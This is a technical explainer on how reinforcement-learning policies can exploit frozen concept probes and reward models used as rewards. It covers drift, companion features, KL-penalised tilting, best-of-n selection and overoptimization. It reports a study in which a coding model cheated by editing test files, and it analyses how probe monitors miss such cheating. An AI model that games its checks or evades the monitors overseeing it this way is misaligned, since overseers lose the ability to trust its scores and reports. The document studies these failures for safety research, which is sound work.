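# How trained policies exploit frozen concept probes used as rewards

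## What a frozen reader is and what freezing prevents

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as the factual accuracy of a statement, from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces a vector, often with thousands of entries, which the next layer takes as input. The simplest probe, a linear one, computes $z = w^\top h + b$ from one such vector $h$ and treats a high $z$ as a sign that the concept is present. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on labeled examples, and a logistic function can turn $z$ into a probability.

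Researchers first used probes to study networks and later to monitor them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes the typical monitoring use, in which a probe flags any prompt whose score reaches a threshold. A newer use is to make the score a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, a reward function assigns each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

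Probes are attractive as rewards mostly because they are cheap. Checking whether a claim is true means looking it up, and a training run produces an enormous number of claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Features as Rewards* that a language model with web search would have cost about $344,000 to score the first 300 steps of their training run. Their probes did it for about $3,800.

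The running example is a question from their paper about which war the Romans were fighting in 66 CE. A factual-accuracy probe should score the correct answer, "the war against the Jewish revolt in Judaea", higher than the incorrect answer, "the Roman-Persian War".

### One training step

Before training, the researchers collect answers from the model, and a trusted grader labels each one true or false. They run the answers through a copy of the model, record its activations, and fit the probe to predict the labels from those activations. After that, neither the probe nor the copy changes. Together they are the frozen reader, and the copy is the probed model.

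In a training step, the policy first writes an answer to the question about Rome. The copy then processes the question followed by the answer, and the probe uses the copy's activations to compute a number called the reader score. The score might be 0.2 for the Persian war or 0.9 for the Judaean one (these values are invented, like the others in this example). The training algorithm uses the score to make that answer a little more or less likely next time.

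The policy computes one set of activations while writing an answer, and the frozen copy computes another while reading it. The probe receives only the copy's activations, so the policy can affect its score only through the words it writes.

Prasad and colleagues drew questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the grader. The policy and the probed model both started as Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One probe locates individual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the policy has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes supply the reward by scoring the retractions and corrections. The pipeline multiplies their score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original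 model gives in ordinary text. Both reward probes reached an AUC of 0.88 on held-out examples, meaning they ranked a good intervention above a bad one in 88% of random pairs, so they made mistakes even before any policy was trained against them.

### Three arrangements that share a name

Papers use "frozen probe" for set-ups that behave quite differently, and a result from one does not carry over to another without argument.

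*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich and Tübingen, uses "frozen" for a probe whose weights stay fixed while the network under it keeps training. Such a probe is still a live reader, because it scores the current activations of the model being trained. At each step the model writes a completion, the probe scores the activations, and the training algorithm backpropagates the score into the model's weights. Activations moved to the acceptable side of the probe's boundary, but harmful behaviour stayed high. The same paper reports much better results from refitting the probe throughout training, though researchers dispute this remedy.

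Prasad and colleagues instead freeze both the probe and the network it reads, which is a copy of the policy from the start of training. The copy and the policy diverge during training because only the policy is updated.

A frozen probe can also read activations from a frozen network unrelated to the policy, as Prasad and colleagues point out. They preferred a copy of the policy's starting point because the shared origin let them run the same probe on the trained policy afterwards, without keeping a second network in memory.

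A frozen reader is a fixed probe on a fixed network, which can be an earlier copy of the policy or a different model. A "frozen" probe on a policy that is still changing is a live reader, so evidence that training defeats it may overstate the danger for frozen readers.

A frozen reference model can also cause confusion. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard loop for training language models with learned rewards, which keeps an unchanged copy of the starting model as a reference. The copy is used only to compute how probable each output is, not to score its quality, and no probe reads its activations.

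### Where the gradient goes

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the average reward fastest. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy writes answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reader score. The aim is to raise the expected score $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. For a frozen reader the gradient is

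$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

The derivation starts from the expected score, which is the sum over all possible answers of probability times score. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so we differentiate only those. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ then turns the result back into an average that the algorithm can estimate from sampled answers.

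This formula multiplies a gradient by the score but does not differentiate the score itself. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) explains that the method needs only sampled values of the reward. It works even when the reward is discontinuous or when the output is discrete, as text is. The update would have the same form whether the reader were a neural network, a lookup table or a person entering scores.

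Suppose the policy gives the two answers about Rome equal probability, and the reader scores the Judaean war 0.9 and the Persian war 0.2. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the Judaean answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.175, so training favours the true answer. If the two scores were swapped, the gradient would be −0.175 and training would favour the false answer equally strongly, because an answer's truth affects the gradient only through the reader's score.

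No gradient flows through the probes here, because their input is sampled text and their score comes back as a plain number. *Features as Rewards*, a web article by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, gives a different account of why the setup is safe. It says the gradient cannot flow through the probes because they run on a frozen copy. But freezing a network's weights does not stop a derivative from passing through it to its input.

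The same holds for a live reader, provided its score enters only as a number. When the probe reads the policy's own activations, $\theta$ affects the expected score twice, once through the probability of each answer and once through the activations that the answer produces. For that situation Schulman and colleagues give a gradient with two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y) \,\right].$$

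The second term would push activations directly towards a better score, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning implementation leaves it out. The code that Lambert prints, for example, multiplies the log-probability of each answer by a number derived from its reward and differentiates only the log-probability. The ETH Zurich experiment does propagate gradients through the probe, which largely explains why its fixed probes failed so readily.

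The design involves two separate choices. The first is whether training uses the probe's score as a scalar reward or differentiates through it. The second is whether the probe reads activations from the policy or from a fixed network. With a scalar reward, no gradient flows through the probe even in a live reader, which reads the policy's own activations, so freezing the network must have another purpose.

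### Two ways for a score to rise

Each update alters weights that the policy uses for everything, so an update that makes one answer more likely also slightly changes the activations the policy computes for all other text. After many updates, a live probe may give the same sentence a different score than it did at the start. This side effect is called representation drift, and it can happen even when training doesn't reward it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward that didn't involve a probe. The performance of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 on later versions, while that of a probe refitted at each version fell only to 0.792. Roughly half of the drop therefore came from the old probe no longer matching the new activations.

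*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also finds drift during continued training. A linear map with an offset, fitted on pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. A pure rotation recovered about half. In those cases, the information was still in the network, but in a form the old probe could not use.

The change in a live reader's average score splits exactly into a part due to different outputs and a part due to drift. Write $s_0(y)$ for the score of an answer when the original model reads it and $s_\theta(y)$ for its score when the trained policy does. Adding and subtracting the same quantity gives

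$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_0] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_0]}_{\text{different outputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_\theta - s_0]}_{\text{representation drift}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training. The first bracket compares new answers with old ones, both read by the original model. The second compares two readings of the same new answers.

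With a frozen reader, the original model does all the reading, so $s_\theta$ and $s_0$ are the same function and the second bracket is zero, no matter how long training runs or how capable the policy becomes. Freezing the reader does not affect the first bracket.

Some of what remains may be real improvement. The rest is semantic evasion, meaning outputs that get a wrong score even when the original model reads them. For example, if a live reader's average rises from 0.50 to 0.90 over training and the original model scores the new answers at 0.75, drift accounts for 0.15 of the rise and different outputs for 0.25. If a fact-checker finds that the share of accurate answers rose from 0.50 to 0.60, only 0.10 of that 0.25 is improvement, and the other 0.15 is growth in the reader's error. A frozen reader would have scored these answers at 0.75, which is closer than 0.90 to the accurate share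 of 0.60 but still too high.

Claims for the frozen set-up sometimes blur the difference between drift and semantic evasion. Goodfire writes that running the probes on a frozen copy allows training to scale without the policy learning to evade them. This is right about drift, but it does not follow for semantic evasion. The article also concludes from the experiment that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. But a change in the policy's representations could not have earned any reward in this set-up, so the experiment did not compare the two. The probes did work about equally well on the trained policy's activations, which suggests little accidental drift in that run. Prasad and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they argue that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in their case, in which hallucinations did fall, and allow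 that further optimization could reverse this.

### Reward models are probes too

Developers already use linear probes as rewards when they train language models on human preferences. The usual method relies on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the developer takes a language model and attaches a small linear layer to its final hidden state, usually at the last token of the answer. Like the probe at the start of this section, that layer multiplies an activation vector by a set of weights and returns one number.

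Developers train a probe on labelled examples without changing the network beneath it. They train a reward model on pairs of answers, with a loss of $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This training normally adjusts the whole network along with the final layer, so the activations also change to improve the prediction. Prasad and colleagues think this difference favors probes, because a highly expressive reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which generalize badly, while a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. That is a reasonable argument that probes will make fewer errors, but it doesn't show that they will make none. Their own probes are also somewhat more flexible than a linear layer, because they use attention to pool information across many tokens.

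Developers also normally hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains against it. In the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, the reward model started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was effectively a frozen reader. Ordinary reward models have thus already had the protection that freezing gives a concept probe, and findings about how policies exploit reward models are directly relevant to frozen probes.

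Much of that knowledge is stated in terms of KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Researchers compute it by sampling answers from the trained policy, dividing each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Lambert gives the common training objective as the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point.

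Lambert notes that KL divergence is not a true distance. One reason is that it depends on the order of the two distributions. If training moves the policy from even odds on the two answers about Rome to 90% on one of them, the divergence is about 0.37 when averaged over the trained policy's answers and about 0.51 when averaged over the starting model's. Both figures are the same whether the favoured answer is true or false.

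## Why a fixed probe misreads unfamiliar outputs

Freezing the reader removes representation drift, so any text it scores wrongly during training would have received the same wrong score before training began. Researchers fit a probe on a limited sample of text, and the policy may later write text unlike anything in that sample. The resulting errors can come from the probe's weights, the activations it takes as input, or the form of the text.

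### Features that accompany the concept

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels. If the true statements in its training set also tend to sound confident, weight on signs of confidence reduces the training error too. Suppose $c$ measures how strongly an answer has the concept and $k$ measures a companion feature. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both follow the normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The probe computes

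$$s = 0.8c + 0.6k.$$

The variance of $s$ is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 2(0.8)(0.6)(0.9) = 1.864$, so its standard deviation is about 1.365. Its covariance with $c$ is $0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 1.34$, so their correlation is about 0.98. The probe is excellent by any ordinary test. But if an answer's $k$ rises by 3 and its $c$ stays the same, its score rises by 1.8, or about 1.3 standard deviations. Someone estimating $c$ from the score would wrongly conclude that $c$ had risen by about 1.3.

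The fitting procedure worked correctly when it gave weight to $k$. When activations contain only a noisy trace of the concept, as they often do, a correlated feature adds evidence about it, so a probe that ignored $k$ would do worse on its training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a set-up built to favour the concept's own features, in which the fitted probe still put some weight on others.

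*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a case of this in a language model that could cheat at programming problems by editing the test file. One set of labels counted cheating only when it worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Monitors trained on those labels recognized successful cheating well, with AUCs between 0.882 and 0.987 among attempts at the same problem. When they had to separate all attempts at cheating from honest work, their AUCs fell to between 0.133 and 0.650. An AUC far below 0.5 means a monitor usually ranked cheating below honest work, which suggests it had learned signs of passing the tests more than signs of tampering with them. Labelling every attempt to cheat as cheating, whether or not it worked, raised the AUCs to between 0.962 and 0.998. The gap was smaller when the model could not edit the tests.

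A probe can also rely on a property of the question that correlates with the concept it is meant to measure. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests. One probe used the activations from which Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, judges a finished program, and it reached an AUC of 0.886. Another used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and reached 0.891. The second probe had information about only the problem, so it could not have been checking the program.

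Among programs for the same problem, the probe on finished programs scored 0.553, barely above chance. Comparing answers to the same problem matters more for a reward, because the update for the question about Rome depended on the difference between two answers' scores. But the result varies by model. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the same kind of probe scored 0.772 within problems and 0.609 when the programming language changed.

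### Directions in which the training data hardly varied

Training activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. If every training example has the same value along a direction, the probe's weight on that direction shifts all their scores equally, and the offset can absorb the shift, so the labels cannot determine that weight.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, developed this argument for image classifiers. Let $u$ be a direction along which natural images do not vary, and replace the classifier's weights $w$ with $w' = w + tu$. Centred images have $u^\top x = 0$, so both classifiers give them the same score, but their scores differ by $ta$ for an input displaced by a distance $a$ along $u$. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates the effect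 with classifiers that separate handwritten 3s from 7s. The outermost pixels are blank in all the images, so $u$ can be a direction that changes only those pixels. As $t$ grew, performance on real digits stayed the same, but the classifier became more vulnerable to small changes along $u$.

Nobody tilts a concept probe on purpose, but noise in the training labels can do something similar. For a linear probe fitted by least squares to $n$ examples, take a direction $u$ that is uncorrelated with the others and along which the activations have variance $\lambda$. If the label noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the weight along $u$ is

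$$\mathrm{SE}(w_u) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}.$$

With $n = 1000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error in the weight is about 0.03 where $\lambda = 1$ and about 3.2 where $\lambda = 0.0001$. A test on similar data cannot reveal this difference. Held-out activations typically move by only $\sqrt{\lambda}$ along each direction, so the error changes their scores by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03, in both cases. But if an output moves the activations by a full unit along the direction where $\lambda = 0.0001$, the error changes its score by about 3.2, up or down at random.

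Researchers usually penalize large weights when fitting a probe, which shrinks the poorly determined weights towards zero. This makes arbitrary scores less likely, but the probe then largely ignores the directions those weights correspond to, even if the concept shows up there in new kinds of text. More data would help, but probes are often fitted on little. Campos and colleagues used 512 examples of each class. Those 1,024 examples can vary along at most 1,023 directions, while a vector with 2,000 entries can vary along 2,000.

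The comparison with images is limited because someone attacking an image classifier can set each pixel separately, whereas a policy can change the frozen copy's activations only by writing text. Some flat directions may be unreachable with any text, and the probe's weights do not show which ones.

### Context that changes what a direction means

The errors described so far come from changes to the network's weights. A probe can also fail when the weights stay the same, because the network represents the same statement differently depending on the text before it.

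In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that each answer was correct equally often, and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the final "Yes" or "No" token to predict whether the answer was factual.

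Their first probe, fitted on questions with no preceding text, cleanly separated true from false answers. They then put a short exchange before each question, in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives some reversed answers. With this exchange included, the probe put true answers on the false side and false answers on the true side. They suggest that the probe may have tracked the answer expected of the model, which is ordinarily the true one, so this looks like another companion feature. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that follows the truth in both situations.

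With the improved probe, they replayed two long conversations through the model, one about whether it is conscious and one in which it describes the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. To summarize the scores they used the margin

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the true and false answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that false answers score higher overall. On general science questions the margin stayed roughly the same. On questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative in both cases.

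The model's own answers also changed after the conversation. Compared with having no preceding text, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret because people can dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are factual.

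Gemma had not written either conversation, which matters because a frozen reader's network always processes text that another model wrote. The result was much the same when the researchers held a similar conversation with Gemma itself. The effect was similar but somewhat weaker in the 12B version, the size that Prasad and colleagues used as their probed model, and the 4B version showed little change.

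Role-play seems to be important. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about consciousness, the representations flipped whenever the speaker changed. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect. The researchers tested only a small set of conversations and did not establish the mechanism, so a long factual answer may distort a probe's readings far less than role-play does.

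### Length, format and task

A shift can be as ordinary as a longer prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, with attack prompts under 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts contained a request buried in computer code, and the harmless ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares five probe designs.

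| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
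| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% |

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across the whole prompt. Suppose a request of 1,000 tokens scores 4 per token and the surrounding code scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99, even though the probe still scores every token of the request correctly. Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt could then produce a high score, and the last design flagged most long harmless prompts.

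Training on long inputs nearly solved the problem of length, at 22 times the training cost. A better way of combining tokens did almost as well without long training inputs. Neither solved the problem of multi-turn conversations, where every design in the table missed at least a fifth of attacks even though the training data included such conversations. These probes score users' prompts, and their miss rates depend on a threshold that the researchers chose mainly to avoid false alarms. A reward uses the score itself, so the miss rates don't translate directly into reward errors, but they show how far scores can move with length and format.

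Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, varied the task as well. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They scored each probe by removing answers, starting with those it rated least reliable, and measuring how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved. The score is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

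On short answers, a simple probe on a middle layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 on familiar data, but 0.32 when the probe was trained on a single dataset from a different task. On long answers and summaries, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Part of that drop depends on how the researchers graded quality. When a language model did the grading, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Probes fitted separately on each kind of data still worked, so the network still contained information about correctness, but that information related to the activations differently in each kind of data.

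### Unusual outputs and selected outputs

A fixed probe can still work on unfamiliar text. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe kept an advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material, one at a time. The mean advantage was 0.100. A probe that is good enough for monitoring under such changes can still be a poor reward, because a reward also determines which outputs become common.

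If a batch of unfamiliar answers in the two-feature example has $k$ displaced by 3, upwards in half of them and downwards in the other half, then half score 1.8 too high and half score 1.8 too low, so the average score is still right. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, so it tends to keep those that scored too high, and the average score of what remains is too high. A natural shift can also push most errors in the same direction, as happened with long inputs to the Gemini probes, but that direction is unrelated to what earns reward.

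Held-out accuracy measures neither problem. A held-out set usually comes from the same collection as the training examples, so accuracy on it estimates the average error on familiar text and gives little warning of errors on unusual text. In the experiments by Stacey and colleagues, a simple probe and a more elaborate one built on attention features both scored 0.63 for short answers on familiar data. After training on a different task, the simple probe scored 0.32, while the elaborate one scored −0.36, which is worse than a random order.

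Selected outputs are even harder to anticipate, because the largest error the policy can reach matters, however rare it is in ordinary text. In the two-feature example, the standard deviation of $k$ around its expected value for a given $c$ is only $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. An answer with $k$ at 3 above that value is nearly seven standard deviations out, and about three in a trillion ordinary answers would go that far. A held-out set of a million would almost certainly contain none, and a single one would barely change an average such as the AUC of 0.88 that Prasad and colleagues measured for their reward probes.

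Adding unusual examples to the test set helps with natural shifts but doesn't measure how the probe handles outputs selected because it misreads them. Kramár and colleagues included attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, and the attention probe missed 43.39% of them, compared with 9.98% of plain short attacks. However, those prompts had not been selected for their ability to fool this particular probe. The researchers acknowledge that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

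### Whether causally used features are safer

One proposed remedy is to read only features that the network uses to produce its answer, on the theory that mere correlates come apart from the concept more easily. Researchers identify such features by intervention. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy part of the source's activations into the base's run:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

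The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a small subspace, and the formula replaces only the part of the activations inside that subspace. If the base's answer changes to match the source's, the subspace controls the answer. A search procedure adjusts $R$ to make this happen as often as possible.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used such subspaces to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, each with two natural shifts, such as added typos or a change of language. The best method copies the relevant subspace from a new input into several familiar ones and checks whether the answers change as expected. It came first in eight of the ten shifted settings.

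That method differs from ordinary probing in more than its features, so comparing the same kind of probe on different features better isolates their effect. Averaged over the ten settings, the AUC was about 0.78 for probes on causal features, 0.71 for probes on the last prompt token and 0.68 for probes on features outside the causal subspace. The advantage over the last token came from three of the five tasks, and the two kinds of probe scored almost the same on the other two.

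Campos and colleagues found much weaker support in code. They used probes to predict whether a model's verdict on a program was right, and tested them on a programming language absent from the training data. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on a six-dimensional causal subspace beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 AUC on average. Probes on random subspaces of the same size reached only 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the causal subspace, so the choice of subspace mattered. But the advantage did not hold for gpt-oss-20b or for predicting whether the program itself was correct, and no method transferred reliably between benchmarks when predicting whether verdicts were right.

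In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but probes on that subspace scored only 0.52 to 0.58 when the language changed. A feature can therefore control the verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right. The fact that a model uses a feature causally is at best a modest reason to expect a probe on it to make fewer errors under natural shifts. Neither paper tested outputs selected for their probe scores.

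A probe that reads the live policy's activations may also be harder to exploit if the policy needs the probed feature to do its work, since distorting that feature to raise the probe's score could damage the policy's performance. A probe that reads a frozen copy lacks this protection, because the policy does not use the copy's features to write its answers. Text that gives one of those features the wrong value may make the copy answer badly, but it leaves the policy's own abilities intact.

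## How training finds the reader's errors

Whether a reader's rare errors matter in training depends on how strongly training favours high scores. This can be worked out exactly for the usual objective, which is the average score minus a KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single question. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives output $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ for its probability afterwards, and $s(y)$ for the reader score. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximize

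$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Since $s = \beta \log e^{s/\beta}$, the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence times $-\beta$ if the denominators added up to one. Dividing them by their total $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

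The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Researchers call this exponential tilting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, study methods that use the same formula to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

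Suppose 70% of the policy's initial outputs are good and the reader scores them 0.70. Another 0.01% are bad, but the reader misreads them and scores them 0.99. The remaining 29.99% are bad and score 0.10. At $\beta = 0.05$, the good outputs have a weight of $0.7 \times e^{14}$, or about 842,000. The misread ones have a weight of $0.0001 \times e^{19.8}$, or about 39,700, and the rest have a weight of about 2. The misread outputs end up with roughly 4.5% of the probability. The table gives the same calculation for other penalties.

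| Penalty β | Good outputs | Misread outputs | Other bad outputs | Average score | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 0.01% | 29.99% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.26% | 0.11% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 4.5% | under 0.01% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.033 | 52% | 48% | under 0.01% | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 99.6% | under 0.01% | 0.99 | 9.2 |

A little training improves this policy a lot. At $\beta = 0.1$ it has almost stopped producing bad outputs, because the reader is right about nearly all of them. Weakening the penalty to 0.05 raises the average score by only about 0.01 and lowers true quality by four points. At 0.02 the reader misreads almost all of the policy's outputs and gives them a nearly perfect average score. This is overoptimization, which means training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the reader's score keeps rising.

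The misread outputs become more likely than the good ones when $\beta$ falls below the difference between their scores divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities, which here is $0.29/\log 7000 \approx 0.033$. Rarity gives little protection because it affects this threshold only through a logarithm. If the misread outputs were a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, the threshold would only fall to about 0.022.

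The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, but real training may stop well short. The algorithm learns from sampled outputs, so an output with a probability of 0.01%, which turns up about once in 10,000 samples, has no effect on the updates until it is sampled. But training can often reach badly misread outputs gradually, including ones the original policy would almost never have written. If the reader gives some weight to confident phrasing, an answer that sounds slightly more confident scores slightly higher, and each update makes even more confident answers more common among the samples.

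### Bounded scores

Probe scores often pass through a logistic function, which keeps them between 0 and 1. This limits how much a misread output can gain, but the limit is low only when the penalty is strong. Tilting can multiply the odds of one output against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$.

Some training algorithms also rescale the scores. Group relative policy optimization, which is widely used, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.70 and one misread answer scores 0.99. After rescaling, the misread answer has a score of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. The rescaled scores would be the same if the misread answer had scored 0.71. Training therefore reinforces a misreading that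 adds 0.01 to the raw score as strongly as one that adds 0.29, so the bound on the raw score no longer limits how strongly a misreading is reinforced.

Rescaling also changes the effective strength of the penalty. Dividing the scores by their within-group standard deviation $\sigma_g$ has the same effect in the tilting formula as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma_g$. If the standard deviation is 0.10, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.5 acts roughly like 0.05. If the policy's answers become more alike and the standard deviation drops to 0.04, the same nominal $\beta$ acts roughly like 0.02. In the example, this drop raises the share of misread outputs from 4.5% to 99.6%.

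### Selecting the best of n samples

There is a simpler way to optimize against a reader, which needs no training. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ outputs from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use it to study overoptimization because they can calculate its KL divergence exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive this, let $u$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary output, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of $n$, the density is $n u^{n-1}$, provided no two outputs tie. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over selected outputs, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$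 and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

In the example, the selection goes wrong whenever the $n$ samples include a misread output. The chance of this is 0.16% with 16 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. Squashing the scores into a fixed range makes no difference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that best-of-n gives the same result under any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order.

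That paper used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 sampled summaries, and compared learned reward models with ROUGE, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Quality deteriorated much sooner with ROUGE, so scores vary a lot in how much optimization they can withstand.

### Measurements on reward models

Most later work on this relationship builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a systematic study of it from OpenAI. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they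 optimized a language model against each small model, called the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, both written in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

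For best-of-n, the gain is largest at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its optimal value. For reinforcement learning, the gain is largest at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

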